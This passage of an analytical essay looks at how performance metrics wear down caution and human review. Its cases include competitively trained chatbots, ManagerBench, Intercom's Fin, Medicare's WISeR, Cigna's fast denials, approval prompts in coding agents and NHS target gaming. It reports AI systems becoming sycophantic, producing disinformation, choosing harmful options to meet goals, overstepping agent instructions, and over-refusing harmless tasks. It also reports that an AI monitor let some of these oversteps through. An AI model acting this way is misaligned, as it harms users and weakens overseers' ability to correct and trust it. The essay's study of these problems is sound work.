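A chatbot could also become less careful because its developer trains it to beat a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions from the same product description, candidate biography or news article, with instructions to remain truthful. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the trained model's writing for false or harmful content.

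The table shows results for the variant with comments. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with the untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Harmful behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
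| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's best-known figure is the 188.6% rise in disinformation in the fifth row. That rise starts from a low base, and about 95% of the posts were still free of detected disinformation. Some of the study's other headline figures combine different models. For example, Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes is quoted beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

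Harmful behaviour increased after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, including some not in the table, such as those for populist rhetoric. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches also fit the theory poorly, because misrepresentation rose although the audience hardly liked them any better. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so part of the harm may come from the extra training rather than from competition. Researchers could measure that part by training a model on versions chosen at random.

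In the one case that the researchers checked, real people, like the simulated audience, preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

### Models that receive a target directly

An AI agent can also get a target in its instructions, much as a manager would. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models an operational goal, such as a higher crop yield, and a choice between an option that met the goal but harmed people and a harmless option that performed worse. The benchmark has 1,428 of these scenarios and 1,012 controls, in which meeting the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. In the controls, a model that gives up its goal is being too cautious. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns below, so it is high only if both are.

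| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Combined score | Goals met across all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 | about 95% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | about 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | about 61% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 44% | 59 | about 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | about 8% |

A manager who tracked only goals would see just the last column, which follows from the first two if nearly all answers were valid. That manager would rank Qwen3-8B first, although it has the worst combined score, and Claude Sonnet 4 last. The low rank is partly fair, because Claude Sonnet 4 usually sacrificed its goal to protect furniture.

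When asked directly, the models judged harm much as people did, so most of their harmful choices came from how they weighed harm against the goal. For some models, adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance lowered harm avoidance by ten points or more. Simhi and colleagues did not train any model on a metric, and newer models have replaced all the ones they tested. Still, the results are evidence against a steady drift towards recklessness, because GPT-5 avoided harming people about twice as often as GPT-4o, even though OpenAI was competing hard for users when it released both.

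### Which harms a backlash corrects

The strongest reply to this argument is that a bad metric may not matter much for long if public complaints can quickly reverse a release. Users complained about the GPT-4o update at once, and some posted absurd examples. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update after only a few days, with some damage to its reputation, and rewrote its release rules within a week.

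Complaints worked here because the fault was obvious, affected many people and looked ridiculous in screenshots, but the correction was only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. This made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people, although Altman had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

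The people most at risk from flattery are also among the least likely to complain about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how often the chatbot was to blame, but several people came back daily for hours at a time, so they would have looked like satisfied customers in a count of return visits. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and studied 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that someone is doing well. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that would do little for users who remain satisfied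 while they get worse.

Some harms are also too rare for an A/B test to detect. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. In a test with 100,000 people on each version, that is about 70 people per group. If a new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if the test tracked these signs. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect 112,000 more people.

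Users don't notice some failures when they happen. A traveller with a false booking confirmation gives the chatbot a good rating and discovers the error later, at the airport. A free user in distress can't know that, before the router was removed, a different model would have answered. Other harms fall on people who are not users, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered. The women protested, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, but Grok's downloads kept rising. The pressure on xAI came from law and publicity, which engagement metrics don't measure.

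Users can also protest against more cautious models. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI made the older model a default option for paying subscribers again the following week, as VentureBeat reported. Users protested again when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they complained about the newer model's extra guardrails, which OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of attachment they had formed. This time OpenAI went ahead with the change. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still choosing GPT-4o every day, so keeping to the more cautious model risked very little of ChatGPT's usage.

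## Human review when each hand-off counts as a failure

Companies that run customer-service desks usually hope customers won't need to come back, whereas chatbot developers want them to return. The measures these companies favour count customers who leave without reaching a member of staff. As with the touchless rate, a system that passes a doubtful case to a person scores worse by definition. It is unclear who bears the consequences when a system fails to hand over a case it should have, and whether a member of staff would have handled that case any better.

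### Containment, deflection and payment per resolution

The containment rate is the share of conversations that start with an automated system and end there. If 1,000 people contact a chatbot and 300 reach a person, containment is 70%, but the other 700 usually include people who gave up. The deflection rate is the share of requests that self-service keeps away from staff. It is harder to measure because someone has to estimate how many people who used self-service would otherwise have called.

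Some vendors now charge by a similar count. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin for $0.99 per "outcome", with at most one charge per conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains which conversation endings count as outcomes.

| How the conversation ends | Fee |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
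| The customer asks for a person, then goes quiet when Fin collects more information (an optional setting) | $0.99 |
| Fin follows a procedure that the buyer designed to end in a hand-off | $0.99 |
| Fin hands over because the customer asks, seems frustrated or meets a general escalation rule | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |

Paying per resolution is better for buyers than paying per message, which would reward long and useless conversations. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom employee argues that the model ties Intercom's income to its buyers' success, since buyers can review what Fin resolved. They can, but the bill tracks success only loosely, because buyers also pay 99 cents when a customer believes a wrong answer or leaves in disgust, as the second and third rows of the table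 show.

Suppose a company sends Fin 1,000 cases. If Fin escalates 10% of them under general rules and resolves the rest, Intercom earns 900 × $0.99 = $891. If it escalates 30%, Intercom earns $693. Fin's published terms for companies that use another supplier's helpdesk, $49 a month including 50 resolutions, give almost the same totals, $890.50 and $692.50. The more cautious setting costs the vendor about $198 per 1,000 cases, or 22% of its revenue from them.

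Now suppose Fin gets 40 of the extra 200 cases wrong, and half of those 40 customers return to the same conversation for help. Intercom deducts the charge for those 20, so it loses $19.80 of the extra revenue and keeps $178.20. In its terms, Intercom doesn't promise a deduction if a customer phones instead, or any compensation beyond the fee for harm caused by the answer. If a human agent costs $5 per case, the buyer saves $900 in staff time on the 180 cases that never reach a person. After paying Intercom, the buyer comes out ahead if each wrong answer costs it less than about $18. At $20 each, the 40 errors cost $800, leaving the buyer $78 worse off while Intercom is still $178 better off. Neither company's accounts include losses that fall on the customers.

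The terms do not penalise every kind of human review, though. If the buyer writes a procedure in which Fin gathers the facts about a disputed payment, for example, and then passes them to a specialist, Intercom earns the same 99 cents as it would for an answer. A vendor paid this way has no reason to discourage planned hand-offs. The buyer has a small one, because it pays for both Fin and the specialist and could avoid Fin's fee by rewriting the procedure as a general escalation rule. Planned hand-offs also do not raise Fin's resolution rate, which still counts only conversations resolved without human involvement. A manager who chose between agents by that rate would favour the one with fewer of these procedures.

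The last row of the table shows a subtler pressure. When a question is ambiguous, Fin can ask what the customer means or answer its best guess. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom gets paid only if Fin guessed. Nothing in the published terms shows that Intercom has tuned Fin to guess more, and by default Fin hands frustrated customers over to a human, which loses Intercom revenue it could have kept by letting them leave.

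### Klarna's return to human staff

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year.

Besides volume, Klarna's announcement reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, that they finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. The last figure is a reasonable guardrail metric, because a customer with a wrong answer often has to ask again. It would still miss people who gave up, and a month is too short for many payment disputes to be resolved.

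In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. The new staff would work remotely and choose their hours, so that customers who wanted a person could always reach one.

Klarna kept its AI assistant and expanded its use even as it brought human staff back for some of the work, a move many commentators took as the assistant's failure. The automated share of the service continued to grow, and in November 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

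Klarna's case gives mixed support to the argument about selection. An impact metric, money saved, had led the company to offer less human contact than its chief executive later wanted, and by that account the people in charge saw the problem only after they had reorganised the service around the metric. But they saw it within about 15 months and acted without being forced to. Klarna was able to notice because it ran the service itself and dissatisfied customers could shop elsewhere. A vendor that earns 99 cents per closed case has less reason to look for such problems.

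### Medicare contractors and averted spending

Patients whose insurer refuses a treatment usually can't shop around in the same way. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors in six states either request approval before providing certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. One private contractor in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. The pilot runs until the end of 2031.

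Contractors earn nothing for an approval. They earn a share of the money that Medicare would have spent when they issue a "non-affirmation", a finding that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the calculation, which amounts to

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the regional benchmark, the average that Medicare recently paid in that area for an encounter involving the treatment. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that WISeR contractors don't get credit for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier q is 100% for a contractor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for one that earns less.

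For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10%, a denial earns the contractor $225 at the full quality score and $202.50 at the lowest. The lowest score therefore cuts a contractor's income by a tenth, which it could recover by issuing 11% more payable denials. The quality multiplier is a weak safeguard on its own, although CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the agency also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a contractor for poor performance.

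Reversals matter more, because CMS pays nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the contractor approves it, and it takes the money back if Medicare later pays the claim on appeal. CMS also waits at least 120 days after each quarter before making the final payment, though it may advance half of the expected amount. The contractor bears the cost of every resubmission and gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment. These rules are a serious attempt to make the metric reflect the harm from wrong denials before the contractor is paid.

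They work only if somebody challenges the denial. A patient who gives up on the injection doesn't, just as a customer who leaves Fin without complaining doesn't challenge its answer. Suppose doctors overturn 80% of wrong denials in the example above. A wrong denial still earns an average of $45, before the cost of the extra paperwork, while the correct approval would have earned nothing.

The main safeguard is human review. Before issuing a non-affirmation, a contractor must have a licensed clinician review the request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules. If the requesting doctor disagrees, they can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. The review requirement makes a denial more expensive than an approval, which offsets some of the incentive to deny. But the guide sets no minimum time for the review, and the clinician works for or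 with a company that earns money only if the request is denied.

Doctors who have at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption, which the contractors had to start granting in July 2026. The exemption spares careful doctors the paperwork, but it also ends any income the contractor gets from denying their requests. A contractor deciding a borderline case for a doctor near the threshold therefore has one more reason to refuse it.

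### The first months of WISeR

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first half of the year. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments combined. The gap was widest in the first three months, then narrowed.

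*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes from the published study. Injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison supports the view that WISeR caused most of the decline in injections, though the seven-point gap in treatments that nobody reviewed suggests that use may also have been diverging between the states for other reasons.

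Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The decline also does not measure the contractors' denials, because some doctors probably stopped submitting requests. Contractors earn nothing from requests they do not receive.

Direct evidence on the denials comes from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that two contractors issued 5,944 non-affirmations, or denials, in three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS expects a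 decision within three days. Without the number of requests, the count of denials doesn't show whether the contractors were strict. But it comes to about 95 denials per working day, few enough for two full-time clinicians to have reviewed each one properly, at ten minutes apiece.

CMS sent letters to four of the six contractors, mostly about a chaotic start. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter and that Ohio's missed two deadlines for opening its online portal. CMS questioned the denials themselves only in its letter to Washington's contractor, citing "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that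 approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two.

The payment formula handles the harm from delay badly. Timeliness affects the quality score, but that score can reduce the payment by at most a tenth, and approvals earn nothing whether they are fast or slow.

Whether WISeR continues seems to depend more on politics than on the contractors' numbers. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, the Senate declined in July to take up a repeal, and a temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest financial effect in the first year, because the treatments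 account for little of Medicare's spending and most of that goes on skin substitutes for wounds, where spending grew largely because of rising prices, which prior authorisation can't affect.

### Review that takes seconds

A rule that a clinician must confirm every denial can remain in force after clinicians have stopped checking the claims. The clearest example is from Cigna, a large US health insurer, and predates the current generation of AI. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and sent mismatches to the company's doctors in batches. The doctors could sign the denials without opening a patient's file.

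Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, that it applied to common and fairly inexpensive procedures, and that nobody lost access to care because patients had already had the treatment. This defence is partly reasonable. If the diagnosis on a claim plainly can't justify a test, spending ten minutes with the patient's file may add little. But in that case the insurer could have called the decision automatic and defended it as such. A doctor's signature implies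 that someone with medical training considered the case, and patients may have relied on that when deciding whether to appeal.

A company can weaken human review by removing the step or by giving reviewers less time. If it removes the step, the share of cases reviewed falls, and anyone who compares the old process with the new one can see why. If it keeps the step but gives reviewers less time, the share stays at 100%, and the change has to be detected from the time spent per case and how often reviewers change the outcome. When a reviewer never changes an outcome, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may not be checking, and only a careful second review of a sample of cases can show which.

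Human review can also become superficial without anyone deciding that it should. If automation increases the number of cases and the budget for reviewer hours stays the same, reviewers have less time for each case. The software company whose engineers doubled their output with AI ran short of reviewers for this reason. The shortage was visible there because many code changes went without any human review. At an organisation that required a signature on every change, reviewers would instead have spent less time on each change before signing.

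Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory on this imbalance. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. As a result, a growing set of tasks is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may gain by deploying AI on these tasks unchecked, because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. The paper offers a model rather than evidence that firms behave this way, and it probably makes verification sound more uniform than it is, since checking whether code passes a test costs far less than checking whether an injection was necessary.

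Concern about automatic denials has continued since the Cigna story. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) states that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased in recent years, particularly at the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. WISeR's requirement for a clinician is a response to this concern. Its value depends on how many minutes the contractors' clinicians spend on each denial, a figure CMS could easily collect.

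### Approval prompts in coding agents

Laziness isn't needed to explain why review became a formality at Cigna, or why it does among programmers who use coding agents. These agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before doing anything that could cause damage. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

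Most of the proposed actions were probably fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But people have little reason to keep reading when almost every action is safe. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 999 times and saves time on every action. Repetition also dulls attention, even in people who mean to be careful. In a 2015 brain-imaging study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time participants saw the same computer security warning.

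Vendors have responded mainly by having their agents ask for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or unapproved websites. In the company's own use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also works within a sandbox and can ask for approval to go outside it. An 84% cut would reduce 100 prompts a day to 16. A user who had spent 25 minutes a day on the 100 prompts, or 15 seconds each, could then spend about a minute and a half on each of the 16 in the same total time.

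Anthropic's next change, an "auto mode" in March 2026, replaced most of the remaining prompts with a second AI model that checks each action and blocks the ones that look risky. In the company's tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% (about nine) of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That could be better or worse than the old arrangement, depending on how many of the same actions a person would have approved on the 80th prompt of the day.

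Users were moving away from approving each step anyway. A study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that newcomers let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, which may well be better supervision.

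Judged by the number of human approvals, all of these changes would look like a loss of caution. But some of those approvals were worth giving up, because a sandbox prevents certain kinds of damage even when no one is paying attention.

### Whether human review improves decisions

If people rarely catch the machine's mistakes, a metric that discourages hand-offs does little harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often make the results less fair. Worse, the presence of a person can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the employee who approved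 the decision.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. For WISeR, his proposal would mean a trial measuring how many unjustified denials the contractors' clinicians catch.

The best summary of the experiments is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things, such as text.

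The effect of combining people with AI also depended on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. If average accuracy is what matters, a rule that sends every case to a person therefore makes least sense where the system is most accurate. Review can still be worthwhile as protection against rare and serious errors, which an experiment on average performance isn't designed to measure.

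These results apply more directly to Cigna's doctors or WISeR's clinicians, who see a recommendation on each case, than to an assistant that hands over only the cases that are hard for it. Selective hand-offs give the person the cases on which they are most likely to outperform the machine. The meta-analysis includes few experiments with selective hand-offs, but its finding about situations where the person is better than the machine to begin with supports this approach.

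A further difficulty is that reviewers' effort isn't fixed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, models an organisation that can give the final say to an AI or to an employee, who has to work to find out which option is best. That work benefits the employee only if it can change the decision, so the more often the AI decides, the less reason the employee has to investigate. The organisation may then lose the knowledge it kept the employee for.

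Roughly, a reviewer who values the effort of investigating a case at $5 and a correct decision at $50 will investigate only if there is more than a 10% chance that their work will change the outcome. If the system is right 99% of the time, that chance is at most 1% on average. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation that needs the employee's effort may do better to give them real authority, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable. Investing less in reliability would be an odd recommendation for medical claims, but an organisation can get a similar effect by occasionally inserting cases with known errors, as airport security does with images of weapons, and rewarding reviewers who find them.

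The evidence best supports protecting hand-offs that are selective and go to people with the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different answer. When a reviewer has to sign off every case in seconds, with no realistic chance of changing the result, the review is mostly wasted effort, and a metric that discouraged it would help the organisation.

### The European Union's oversight rule

European law already tries to require useful human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this work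 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a watch list, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article does not otherwise require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum review time or target for how often overseers should disagree. The word "effectively" would make an approval signed in 1.2 seconds hard to defend, but a regulator would have to ask for the timings to discover it. Most customer-service chatbots and coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the rule would seldom apply to a company that closes support cases too readily.

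The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. That May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

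## Public funding tied to technology use and performance targets

WISeR has run for less than a year, so it is too early to know how its denials have affected patients' health. Governments have tied money and careers to measured performance for decades, and some of the older schemes have comparison groups, audits and court records. None of them involved chatbots or coding agents, but they do test two premises of the argument, that caution can lower a metric and that the metric can miss the harm from less caution. They also include at least one target that probably saved lives.

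### What HITECH paid for

The US Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in 2009 to get hospitals and doctors to keep electronic records. A software company first had to declare that its product met federal criteria and pass a test by an approved independent certifier. Hospitals and doctors could then claim payments for adopting the certified software and making "meaningful use" of it, a term the health department defined. An adoption metric thus became a target, and the certificate was the main assurance that the software worked.

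Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among hospitals that did not qualify, growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. The increase was 11 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second, so the payments seem to account for about 7.8 points a year. The two groups were not closely matched, though, because the programme paid acute-care hospitals, which were already adopting faster and might have pulled further ahead without help.

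The whole programme cost $27 billion, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the acute-care hospitals' share at $21 billion and the number of eligible hospitals in the study at 4,268. If the payments raised adoption by 7.8 percentage points a year for five years, about 1,660 of those hospitals adopted because of them, at roughly $12.6 million each. Much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

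Whether the program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records was worth the money depends on how hospitals used the records, which a count of adopters doesn't measure. In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein conceded that it might not feel like money well spent yet, but expected that it would a decade later. In a message reproduced by Fierce Healthcare, Jha called using the records to improve care "the hard part".

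### Sixteen drug codes

One certification criterion required software to be able to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database. The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, passed by typing the 16 codes in the test directly into its program. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, the software also kept an inaccurate log of what users did and, in some situations, failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for dangerous drug interactions.

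These are safety functions, and a doctor who relied on them could harm a patient without knowing why. The same doctor would have counted as a success in the adoption figures. eClinicalWorks settled in 2017 without a finding of liability and denied wrongdoing in a statement quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

A certifier who drew 16 codes at random from the database would have caught a program that contained only 16. Random tests are less effective at catching smaller gaps. Software that lacked one code in ten would still pass nearly one time in five, and software that lacked one in 100 would pass about 85% of the time. In this case, a software technician who had worked for New York City's health service brought the lawsuit and received about $30 million of the settlement as a whistleblower.

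The government also alleged that eClinicalWorks failed a requirement to let doctors transfer their patients' data to another vendor's software. A practice that discovers a safety defect but can't move its records may have to keep using the product, so this failure would have helped eClinicalWorks retain customers who thought its software was unsafe. The settlement required the company to tell customers promptly about safety problems, offer to transfer their data without penalty, and pay for an outside body to assess its quality controls.

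eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor accused. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) describes similar allegations of false certification against Greenway and Practice Fusion. Three cases can't establish how common the practice was, and certified software with defects may still have been safer than paper. They do suggest a commercial disadvantage for honest vendors, since a company that built the whole drug database spent more and got the same certificate. Whether honest vendors lost customers as a result is unknown.

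### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors its records software for free and earned money from drug companies. In 2013 it began talks with an opioid manufacturer, which court papers call Pharma Co. X, about using the software to further the manufacturer's marketing goals. The companies dropped an early idea for a tool to screen patients for their suitability for long-term opioids, including any history of substance abuse. They instead built an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which were more dangerous than immediate-release opioids and more profitable for the manufacturer.

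Practice Fusion admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that it had estimated the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, in return for a fee of just under $1 million. It also admitted that a summary of the first planning call defined success as "increased prescriptions".

The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and then choose a treatment plan. Its menu listed extended-release opioids as equal alternatives to physiotherapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Federal guidelines published during the design work advised doctors to start with immediate-release drugs, if they used opioids at all. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left them out of the alert. Five months after launch, Practice Fusion's own data suggested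 that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the drug types it compared, with 39% of patients reporting less pain. The alert stayed in use until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

Doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The alert's effect may be smaller than this difference, because parts of the alert appeared only for patients in pain, who are more likely to get opioids anyway.

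The metric that shaped this alert was a drug company's sales, so the case is weaker evidence against paying for adoption than it first appears. HITECH contributed indirectly, by paying doctors to use certified software regardless of who had paid for the advice inside it. The alert would also have looked impressive if judged by its reach, since it had been shown to 97,000 healthcare providers by the end of November 2016.

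Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end the criminal and civil investigations. It settled the civil part without admitting liability. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the government alleged that the company had misrepresented a data-export feature to get its certificate and had later disabled the feature completely. If the allegations are true, even an honest test would have shown only what the product did on the day of the test. The criminal settlement required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before launch, so someone outside the company could block one.

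### Star ratings for English hospitals

Targets for English hospitals put more pressure on managers than HITECH did, and researchers could compare the results with those in the rest of the United Kingdom. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS). The rating drew on about 50 measures, but a few "key targets", including waiting times, mattered most. Managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror".

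Ambulance response times show how much a metric changes when its target carries consequences. From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. The star ratings included this target from 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Reported waits for planned operations also fell. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

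Some organisations met their targets in ways that did nothing for patients.

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Recorded times between eight and nine minutes as under eight |
| Deal with emergency patients within four hours | Kept them in ambulances outside until staff were ready, or cancelled planned operations while the measurement lasted |
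| Find a bed for emergency admissions within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| See a family doctor's patients within 48 hours | Refused to book appointments further ahead |

Inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. People misremember how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the 19-point gap.

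One large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, the worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe. This case is also the closest match to the argument about cautious AI, because a follow-up checks whether earlier treatment is still working but takes clinic time from new patients, so skipping it improves the waiting-time figures.

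Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically. In one round of spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suspect that honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming the targets too, a process they compare to Gresham's law, in which bad money drives out good. The effect would resemble selection, although every organisation stays in business. Their evidence is thin because it comes from scattered inquiries, none of which followed the same organisations over time.

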